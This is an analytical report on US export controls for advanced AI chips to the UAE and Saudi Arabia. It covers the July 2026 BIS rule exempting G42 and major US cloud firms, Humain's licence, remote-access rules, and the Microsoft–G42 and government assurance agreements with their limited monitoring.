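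A host government that refuses to consent to a check can expose the company involved to US trade restrictions. BIS can put a company it couldn't check on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if the host government continues to prevent the check for another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, the export blacklist. The company would lose its suppliers because of the host government's decision, even if it had done nothing wrong.

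### From Microsoft's first licences to the Humain and G42 approvals

Microsoft was one of the few companies to get export licences for the UAE under the Biden administration. Microsoft says it got them because of its work to meet the cybersecurity and national security conditions they required, but it has not published those conditions.

In autumn 2024, BIS introduced a validated end-user program for data centers. BIS would review a data center's security, suppliers and customers in advance, and exporters could then supply it without individual licences. In return, the operator had to submit reports and accept visits by American officials. The United States could also ask the host government for assurances.

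The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and dividing countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a near-total ban. Most countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, faced caps on the total computing power they could import. Companies that met strict security standards could build beyond the caps.

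Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden-era rules, arguing that the rules would push allies towards Chinese suppliers (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

BIS left the worldwide requirement in the EAR but continued to enforce it only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS hadn't completed the notifications to Congress that this non-enforcement policy required, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement for the diffusion rule, according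 to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A host state that reads only the regulations will therefore think the controls are stricter than they are. If it plans around current practice, it is relying on an enforcement policy that BIS could change quickly.

After abandoning the diffusion rule, the administration went back to licensing individual companies. Microsoft's September 2025 licences came with what the company calls "updated and stringent technology safeguards". In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

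A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, eight times as many as an A100. If each GB300 counts as one processor, 35,000 of them equal about 280,000 A100s, more than three times the total that Microsoft's licences allowed. This time the chips were going to Gulf companies rather than to Microsoft.

Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS said it was discussing these with the two companies and would monitor compliance (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). Its statement didn't set out the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising them, which would help other Gulf companies know what to prepare for. Host governments would also learn what their own national companies were reporting to Washington.

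### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Until 10 July 2026, the UAE was in D:3 and D:4, the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. The new rule then moved it to A:5, a group of close partners that qualify for generous exceptions. The UAE is the only member of A:5 that doesn't belong to any multilateral export control regime, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*.

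On its own, the move would have ended the licence requirement on advanced chips for everyone in the UAE, because BIS enforces that requirement based on these groups. BIS therefore wrote a separate provision that keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts only the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8. Some of these recipients can also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows exporters to ship other sensitive goods without a licence if the parties meet conditions on paperwork and use.

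| Recipient | Advanced chips | Other sensitive goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed | No | Set by each licence |
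| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Licence needed | No | Set by its licence |

Every end user and the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the goods, must be on the list. According to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), listing the purchaser alone isn't enough, so an approved company can't lawfully buy chips for an unlisted party.

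The approval for government agencies includes the Ministry of Defense but excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees. A ministry could therefore buy chips and run its own cluster, with no foreign operator to question. A state-owned company would need a licence or its own place on the list to own the cluster.

Khazna's position is less clear. The US companies' approvals extend to their subsidiaries, but the entry for G42 lists only one other company, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna can presumably keep housing Microsoft's servers, since Microsoft receives and uses them. It should ask BIS before accepting any chips for itself.

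Companies that want to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund, still needs licences, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it.

Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts dangerous end uses and end users, also still applies after approval. Without a licence, G42 can't pass its chips to a company on the Entity List or knowingly supply them for a nuclear weapons program. Morgan Lewis points out that "knowing" something under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. If a new customer wanted to buy a thousand of G42's servers and wouldn't name its owners, G42 couldn't safely ignore the warning sign. G42 would also need authorisation to sell chips to a company in Dubai that isn't on the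 Entity List, and might need it to send them abroad.

### The condition that G42 and Core42 become US companies

In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their status. It didn't define a US company. (Egan and colleagues give the deadline as 10 April, but the published rule has 6 April.)

The binding part of the rule, however, ends both companies' approval automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it doesn't mention becoming American. On a strict reading, G42 could reincorporate in Delaware and still lose its status if BIS did nothing. G42 would be wise to get BIS's decision in writing before changing its ownership.

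Becoming a US company could mean setting up a legal headquarters in an American state, accepting an American parent company or selling most of the shares to Americans. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become majority-owned by US investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

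Export control lawyers told the same outlet that they had never seen such a clause. Washington may have added it as a checkpoint in case chips reached China. It may also have wanted leverage, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the status than to restructure the company for it, according to EnterpriseAM.

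Restructuring could change who has access to information at the Emirati sites. G42 sells governments "sovereign AI", promising that their data will stay under their control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, argues that American ownership would destroy this pitch by exposing the data to US law. He is probably right about the marketing, but the legal change might be smaller than it sounds. Core42 has a data center in New York and a lease in Minneapolis, so an American court might find that it already has jurisdiction over the company.

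The UAE would keep its territorial jurisdiction over G42's sites whoever owned the company. But if G42's owners and lawyers were American, an Emirati official who now gets information from the company informally might start getting the sort of answers she gets from Microsoft.

### What monitoring remains without a licence

The July rule sets no site-security standard for approved chip recipients and doesn't require them to report their customers. It doesn't require G42 to tell BIS how many chips it has installed or who is renting them. BIS set such requirements when it gave G42 a licence eight months earlier.

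Section 750.7(i) of the EAR releases companies from licence conditions once the same goods can go to them without a licence. Unless BIS arranged otherwise, this could have ended the earlier conditions on chips that Microsoft and G42 already had. Officials who rely on American monitoring of those chips should ask both companies whether they still file the reports.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of H200s and weaker chips for buyers in China. An applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks and list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer must also limit access to the computing it rents out. Oddly, the published conditions are much more detailed for a Chinese buyer of H200s than for an approved Emirati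 buyer of far better chips. The United States trusts the UAE more, but it can't determine who is using the chips from trust alone.

American officials have other sources of information. Companies must keep export records for five years. Exporters normally file an electronic declaration when they ship valuable goods from the United States, but servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi may not appear in those filings. The export control officer in the UAE can ask to visit a site. Nvidia's records and tracking tool could also help if the company shares them.

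The United States can also threaten to remove G42 from the list. This gives G42 a strong reason to answer questions, but US officials have to know enough to ask them. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, and each of those applications would have given it a chance to examine a buyer.

Most of the remaining monitoring probably depends on side agreements. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (May 2025) promised "robust US security standards" for the planned Abu Dhabi campus and a working group to monitor progress. After the group met in March 2026, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also noted progress on G42's Regulated Technology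 Environment, the company's compliance system for controlled chips.

G42 had offered more monitoring in February 2026. Combs reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress the company would track chips cryptographically and verify end users. Helberg said a "common operating picture" could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters. If G42 built this system as he described, the United States might see more than it did under the licence.

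But Helberg called the plan voluntary, and G42 had announced only an intention to develop it. In March the State Department still described the common operating picture as something G42 and its American partners were exploring. G42 has a strong reason to pursue it before April 2027, when it will want BIS to renew its approval. It would have less reason afterwards if BIS made the approval permanent. Microsoft and G42 also have a binding assurance agreement that covers security and customer checks. Only the companies can enforce it, so it is weaker than a licence condition, and BIS can't punish a breach unless the breach also violates export law.

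The Emirati government could ask for the same information about the data centers' operations that the United States receives. It would have a good argument, since the chips are on its territory and the two governments are supposed to be monitoring the arrangement together. American officials might worry about how the UAE would use customers' names, but they could hardly object to sharing a count of the chips.

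### Saudi Arabia's licence compared with the UAE's status

In November 2025, G42 and Humain had the same quota and similar conditions. Since then, the UAE has received a standing exemption, while Saudi Arabia still depends on licences that BIS can revoke for a specific product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that Saudi access "may be ephemeral".

Ties to China don't clearly explain the difference between Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. The UAE's G42 has divested from Huawei, but Emirati state funds still invest in China. Park gives more weight to defence and compliance. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it shares only with India, and it hosts an export control officer. Park said it wasn't clear whether Saudi Arabia's Humain had a similar arrangement. The UAE also agreed its AI framework six months before Saudi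 Arabia did.

A licence is less convenient for Humain, but it gives the US and Saudi governments a firmer basis for monitoring. Humain must report to BIS, and a Saudi regulator could ask for copies of those reports. The regulator could also use the licence's limit on chips to estimate how many should be in the kingdom. An Emirati official has no such limit to work from, because G42 can now buy as many chips as its suppliers will sell it.

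The UAE's status is also less secure than it sounds. Export control law exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedure, so it issued the July rule as a final rule without first inviting public comments. It could remove a company from the list, or the whole country from A:5, in the same way. Revoking one licence would be simpler and less embarrassing, but neither country has a right to the chips enforceable in an American court.

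### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Some US controls depend on where a company is headquartered rather than where the chips are. Since November 2023, a company needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia, therefore needed a licence even when neighbouring Malaysian companies didn't.

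After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters were unsure whether the older license requirement for the most powerful chips still applied, because the rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. In June, BIS's follow-up *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

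Under the two policies, a Chinese group may have a better chance of getting H200s in China than in Malaysia. BIS will review an application to send the chips from the United States to a company in Shenzhen case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial to the same company's subsidiary in Johor. This probably reflects the fear that foreign subsidiaries will get around the controls.

Exporters now have to trace who owns their customers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recommends identifying the ultimate owners of every customer, wherever it operates. A host state's company register could make this much easier, and the host could ask exporters for their findings in return. But ownership is different from headquarters, so a Singapore-based company with Chinese shareholders may fall outside the rule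 if its parent really is in Singapore.

The May guidance lets "bona fide operators" of existing data centers continue to use, store, service and dispose of their chips until BIS says otherwise. BIS didn't define the term, but Baker McKenzie thinks it could cover several of the businesses involved in a data center. The firm advises operators to review their obligations when they take on customers, add capacity or change their services. Under the guidance, the Johor subsidiary might be allowed to keep its old servers running even if BIS refused it new ones.

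### Renting chips from another country

A Chinese company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. BIS has long treated remote use of a computer as a service rather than an export of the computer. If a company in Shanghai rents H100s in Johor, the chips don't move and their end user is still the cloud company, so the customer normally doesn't need a licence.

BIS still restricts some uses. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned that a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS can also blacklist a foreign company that does such training or provides it for others, even if the company hasn't broken any export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. These restrictions would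 not cover a Chinese retailer training a model to recommend shoes. An operator may be unable to tell whether a customer's training is restricted, particularly if the customer encrypts its work.

BIS can control remote use through licence conditions, as it does in its rule on H200s for China. If BIS required an operator in Riyadh to get BIS approval for every Chinese customer, the operator would have to comply to keep its chips. But this works only while the operator needs a licence, so the July rule removed BIS's most direct way to limit who could rent chips from G42.

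Two bills in Congress would give BIS other tools. The Remote Access Security Act would let it require licences when foreigners use controlled chips over a network in ways that threaten national security. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. Neither bill was law at the time of the House vote, so an operator should check their current status before signing a long contract with a Chinese customer.

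The first bill would matter more to a host state. Microsoft might need permission from Washington before serving a customer in Shanghai from a data center in Johor, even though the customer, the chips and the electricity were all outside the United States. Malaysia could object that this interfered in its domestic economy. The United States would reply that it was regulating an American company and American technology, and that selling computing has much the same effect as selling the chip. Both arguments are reasonable, but Malaysia would have trouble preventing Microsoft from complying with the American rule.

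### The case for easing controls and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent misuse of American technology as reasons for the July rule. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report. It has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and to match its own AI construction with investment there.

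Supporters also make a strategic argument. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States is in a "compute marathon" with China and needs foreign partners to help build more capacity. Licensing slows this down because an application can take months. If Microsoft has money, electricity and a finished building in the UAE, leaving the building empty during the license review doesn't make anyone safer.

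This argument is stronger for Microsoft than for G42. Gulf data centers add to American computing capacity only if the United States can be sure that its companies, and not its rivals, will have access to their chips. The United States has considerable control over Microsoft wherever the company operates. It has to rely more on monitoring with G42, and the published rule requires very little monitoring.

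Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made the related objection that being a great partner against Iran didn't show that the UAE could keep a data center secure. Other critics worry about China getting access to the chips, or about building so much advanced computing outside the United States at all. Better monitoring could address only the first of these worries.

The Trump family's business ties have caused a separate dispute. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. In his financial disclosures, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Tahnoun controls G42, which now gets chips without a licence. MGX, whose licence applications BIS intends to favour, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest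 $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told Kessler at a hearing that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Kessler said he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty executives, and called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements.

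Nobody has publicly shown that the investment influenced the rule. The war could also explain the timing, and both may have contributed. But the dispute makes the secrecy around G42's obligations harder to defend. If BIS published the security requirements and some evidence that G42 was meeting them, critics could judge the arrangement without trusting the officials who approved it.

The UAE also has an interest in monitoring the chips. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate the chip approvals if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he didn't expect a complete reversal, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. Even so, if the next administration asked where the chips were, the Emirati government would be in a better position with its own reliable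 count than if it had to rely on G42's word.

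## Government and company assurance agreements in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In an assurance agreement, a company or government makes promises about security, access and use to a business partner or another government. These promises can therefore outlast licence conditions, which apply only while a company needs the licence. They became more important in the UAE in July 2026, when G42 and the largest American cloud companies stopped needing licences for advanced chips. G42 had made its promises to Microsoft in 2024, and the Emirati government made others to the United States in 2025. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI deals with the United States in November 2025. The parties have publicly described these agreements, but apparently none has published a full text.

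### What Microsoft and G42 agreed

When Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024, it said that a "detailed Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the companies' work on security and compliance. Despite the name, Microsoft later called the agreement a "binding framework between two private companies", which they had developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The governments received assurances, but Microsoft doesn't describe either as a party.

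According to Microsoft, the agreement ensures that both companies meet or exceed American standards on physical and cyber security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft hasn't said which standards. This omission matters most for data protection and responsible AI, because the United States had no general federal law on either subject when the companies signed. The agreement could require a lot or very little, depending on which standards they chose.

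In May 2024, Microsoft executives told Reuters that under the deal, G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and wouldn't let Chinese firms use it to train AI models, according to Gulf Business' *Microsoft, G42 deal could transfer US AI tech abroad*. US regulators had proposed a similar rule on customer checks but hadn't adopted it, so the contract went further than American law. It is unclear from the reported ban whether a Chinese firm may rent the chips to run a finished model. Executives from both companies later told CSIS that the new UAE sites were for running models, so the ban may cover a use the sites weren't meant for.

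In September 2024, Semafor reported two further restrictions, which CSIS repeats. G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. These are sensible terms for a company that reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, the Emirati hacking firm, but they would be hard to enforce. If G42 encrypts a job, Microsoft can't see whether a video-analysis program is detecting damaged pipes or a dissident's face. It is also unclear whether the surveillance ban extends to G42's customers, or whether the UAE's own ministries count as "other governments".

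According to the same reporting, the sites had military-grade encryption, and US Defense Department contractors audited them for weaknesses that China could exploit. This is the most concrete evidence of outside auditing, though it is second-hand. Microsoft mentions only a compliance system based on "industry best practices and auditing standards". Neither account identifies who receives the auditors' findings, which an Emirati official would particularly want to know.

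Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that the company might export model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a second phase of the deal, but he gave no firm date (The Japan Times, 2024). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. By November 2025 Microsoft was using its UAE chips to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip has to load a model's weights to run it, so some weights are presumably in the country already. Microsoft didn't explain what the agreement requires it to do to protect them.

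### Penalties and London arbitration

Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). If Microsoft discovered that G42 had let a Chinese company train a model on Azure, it could demand a penalty. If G42 refused to pay, private arbitrators in London would decide the dispute instead of an Emirati court. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce such decisions under the New York Convention of 1958, so Microsoft could then ask a court in Singapore, for example, to seize G42's property there.

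The threat of a penalty gives G42 a reason to comply, but it doesn't protect either government very well. By the time the arbitrators ruled, the Chinese company would already have its model. Arbitration is usually private, so the governments might not hear about the breach. Microsoft would also be punishing a company that it partly owns, that controls its landlord and that has Microsoft's president on its board. It might still act to protect its reputation in Washington, but it might not do so quickly or openly. The published accounts don't mention any penalty that G42 could impose on Microsoft.

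By Smith's account, the US government's role in this was informal. He said that with Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something." Her department said export controls would govern any transfer of technology. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the executive branch hadn't given Congress a comprehensive briefing, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Microsoft-UAE AI Partnership Sparks National Security Concerns*.

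Microsoft says it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress and changed the agreement to address their suggestions. Both accounts could be true, because a company can discuss a draft with some congressional offices without the administration briefing anyone.

### G42's security controls

G42 gave the CSIS researchers documents that listed four groups of controls:

- ordinary data center policies on staff, cybersecurity and campus security;
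- US export licence requirements, such as excluding companies on the Entity List, undergoing inspections, keeping records and telling BIS about any failure to comply;
- more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures from NIST, the US government's standards institute;
- stricter customer checks.

The number of NIST controls isn't very informative, because many of the catalogue's more than 1,000 controls and optional enhancements leave important details to the organisation. One control, for example, requires an organisation to disable people's accounts after they leave but lets it choose the deadline, so G42 could set a limit of one hour or one month. CSIS researchers had a similar reservation, saying that the effectiveness of cybersecurity often depends on technical details and that they didn't have enough of these to judge.

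G42 adopted the NIST controls voluntarily, so it could presumably drop one without breaking any rule, unless its agreement with Microsoft requires that control. Its licence conditions may have ended when it stopped needing a licence. An official who wants to rely on the 2024 list should ask G42 which controls are still in force and what obliges it to keep each one.

A G42 executive told CSIS that the company's controls were stricter than either Microsoft or the US government required. G42 therefore chose to take on some of the compliance costs it complained about, presumably to win American approval. Emirati officials were frustrated that American requirements kept changing and that nobody had told them what the UAE would have to do to get a better export classification. "As a partner we need stability," one of them said. The UAE has since got the better classification, though G42's own approval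 is still temporary.

### The CSIS researchers' visit

Four people wrote the CSIS report: Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They visited the UAE in October 2024 with a group of American technology and security scholars. The Emirati government paid for the travel and accommodation of some of the group, while RAND paid for its own participants. The UAE's embassy suggested some of the meetings, which the group was free to refuse. CSIS funded the research and writing, and says the UAE had no input into the report.

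The researchers met senior officials and executives and toured a 21 MW data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them its security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found this plausible and saw nothing to contradict it. Their assessment is weaker evidence than an auditor's finding because they were judging the companies' description and could not test most of it.

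A hosted tour can show that a building has fences, guards and locked server cages, but not who holds the administrator passwords, whether someone abroad logged in the night before, or whether the guards follow the same routine when there are no visitors. The site's 21 MW was also equivalent to only about 6% of Khazna's capacity at the time, which was reportedly 360 MW across 24 data centers.

Even if the companies' description is accurate, the security might not be good enough. CSIS says that commercial data centers mostly protect against cybercrime and privacy breaches rather than a full attack by a state such as China. It cites a RAND finding that protecting model weights requires much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers currently achieve. G42 could therefore keep its promise to meet American standards and still lose a model to Chinese intelligence. Data centers in the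 United States have the same weakness, so it isn't a reason to distrust the UAE in particular.

### Chinese equipment and investments

AJOT reported that before Microsoft's investment, a leading US lawmaker had called for sanctions on G42 over alleged links to Chinese businesses, including Huawei. G42 "categorically" denied any connection to China's government or military industry and said it had been aligning itself with its American partners since 2022.

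G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. One of its representatives admitted that much of the equipment had already lost most of its value, so the loss was smaller than the figure suggests. Microsoft officials said that their staff had seen people removing and discarding Huawei equipment at G42's sites. Microsoft isn't a neutral source, because it wanted the deal to succeed, but it also had good reason to make sure the equipment was gone, since a company that supplies and maintains a data center's network equipment may be able to access the data passing through it.

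The evidence on investments is more doubtful. G42 said that in November 2023 it sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies, xFusion, Honor and ByteDance, which created TikTok. Its investment arm told the *Financial Times* in February 2024 that it had sold all its holdings in China. But in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS thought this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment.

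CSIS also found it peculiar that China hadn't publicly complained about the scrapped equipment, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar actions. CSIS suggested that the Chinese and UAE governments might have a quiet agreement. China's silence is weak evidence of one, because China could also be protecting its trade with the UAE, which the UAE government put at $82 billion in 2023, excluding oil.

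A data center's security depends more on the equipment than on the shares, since owning part of ByteDance doesn't let ByteDance use a chip in Ajman. But the transfer to Lunate suggests that the UAE's promises may be narrow. One official told CSIS that decoupling from China had to happen "in that isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology. Another said policymakers considered a complete break "anathema". The telecom company e& has continued to work with both Huawei and Microsoft. As Microsoft describes the assurance agreement, it binds only Microsoft and G42, so it wouldn't stop e& or Lunate from dealing with Chinese companies.

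### The US–UAE framework of May 2025

In September 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Mohamed bin Zayed told their officials to develop a government-to-government memorandum on AI, according to the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. The statement carried the names of the two national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoun. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, was therefore negotiating for the Emirati government on a subject in which his company had a large commercial interest.

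The US and the UAE announced a framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The UAE's foreign ministry and the US Commerce Department released the same short summary, which refers to "joint commitments" on protecting technology and provides for a working group to "implement, monitor and assess progress". According to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE also promised to align its national security regulations further with American ones. The wording of that promise isn't available, so readers can't examine what it requires, as they can with the article containing Malaysia's similar promise about export controls.

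Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework is legally binding. Governments can make a binding agreement under almost any title, and they also use the word "commitments" for political promises that no court would enforce. The summary doesn't mention penalties or a way to settle disputes. In practice, the United States could withhold chips if it thought the UAE had broken its promises, and the UAE could slow its investments in the United States.

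The UAE's ambassador in Washington made the strongest claim about monitoring. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" with physical and cybersecurity rules for approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology. Al Otaiba said these rules involved regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". He repeated this in a Fox News article, *US and UAE forge groundbreaking high-tech partnership based on AI*, and pointed out that the UAE already had an Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation. That office could plausibly provide the oversight, though he didn't say it would.

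The working group was supposed to be set up within 30 days. It met on 26 March 2026, more than nine months after that deadline, and it isn't clear whether it had met before. The State Department said afterwards that G42's Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government. The two countries also agreed to "deepen technical exchanges" on how they implement export controls and screen investments. By May the first advanced chips for the partnership had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

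G42 has begun piloting its "common operating picture", according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The system is meant to track every workload and token (word fragment) and to give "US partners" a real-time view of American AI chips in the UAE.

The embassy doesn't explain whether tracking tokens means counting them, which would show how busy a cluster was, or reading them, which would reveal what its users were asking. It also isn't clear which chips the system covers. Helberg, the US under secretary of state, spoke of clusters "used and owned by G42". If he was right, the system would leave out the chips Microsoft runs in Ajman.

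The UAE also signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 14 January 2026, part of a State Department initiative on economic security. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries have joined too. The embassy describes the declaration as one of a set of "interlocking commitments" that protect American technology, but doesn't mention any monitoring duty, audit right or penalty in it.

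### The US–Saudi agreements of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an AI memorandum of understanding during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes it in one sentence, which says that Saudi Arabia gets access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". When the journalist Alexandra Kelley asked for more details, the White House said none were available. "Foreign" presumably refers to China, but Saudi Arabia is also foreign to the United States, so it is unclear from this sentence whether the memorandum restricts the Saudi government.

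The next day, the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025). Their *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the supply of advanced chips, AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. It doesn't describe the "shared security commitments" it refers to, mention audits or customer checks, or explain how the partnership relates to the previous day's memorandum.

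The Saudi government emphasised what it would receive. Gad (2025), in *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership*, reports that the communications ministry mentioned advanced chips, data centers, joint research and the transfer of knowledge. The White House described a deal to protect American technology. The accounts are compatible, but neither includes a way for Saudi Arabia to find out what a company such as Google is running in the kingdom. For now, the firmer obligations in Saudi Arabia are probably the security and reporting conditions in Humain's chip licence.

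### The agreements side by side

The table groups the two Saudi texts because little is known about either. "Unknown" means the parties haven't disclosed such a term, though one may exist.

| | Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | US–UAE framework, May 2025 | US–Saudi memorandum and partnership, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Microsoft and G42 | US and UAE governments | US and Saudi governments |
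| Legal force | Binding on the companies, according to Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monitoring duties | G42 checks who uses Microsoft's technology | A working group monitors progress, and the governments work together on customer checks | Unknown |
| Audit rights | Press reports of audits by US defence contractors, terms unknown | Regular audits, according to the UAE's ambassador, terms unknown | Unknown |
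| Remedies | Microsoft can penalise G42 through London arbitration; G42's remedies unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | Companies' descriptions only | Short official summary | One-sentence description and a joint statement |
| Host government's right to information | Unknown | "Active oversight", according to the ambassador, terms unknown | Unknown |

It is reasonable to keep some details of the agreements secret, because a list of security controls would help an attacker and customers may not want the public to know where they rent their computing. But the governments could disclose whether the agreements are binding, who may order an audit and who sees the results without helping anyone break in.

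Al Otaiba compares the AI framework with the UAE's nuclear cooperation with the United States, but the framework lacks much of what the 2009 nuclear agreement contains. The nuclear agreement is binding, and its text is public. The UAE gave up uranium enrichment under the agreement. It must also keep accounts of its nuclear material, and international inspectors check both the material and the accounts. Neither government has said that the AI framework gives the Emirati government a similar duty to count the chips.

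### What the host government gets

The UAE and Saudi Arabia gain a great deal from these agreements, including chips, investment and better relations with Washington, but it is much harder to identify what information they receive.

The Microsoft–G42 agreement was meant to reassure the Emirati government as well as the American one. But its public terms mostly restrict G42, and Microsoft enforces them. They don't require Microsoft to tell the UAE who rents its chips. If a ministry in Abu Dhabi suspected an American customer of misusing Microsoft's servers in Ajman, it couldn't rely on any known term of the agreement to find out.

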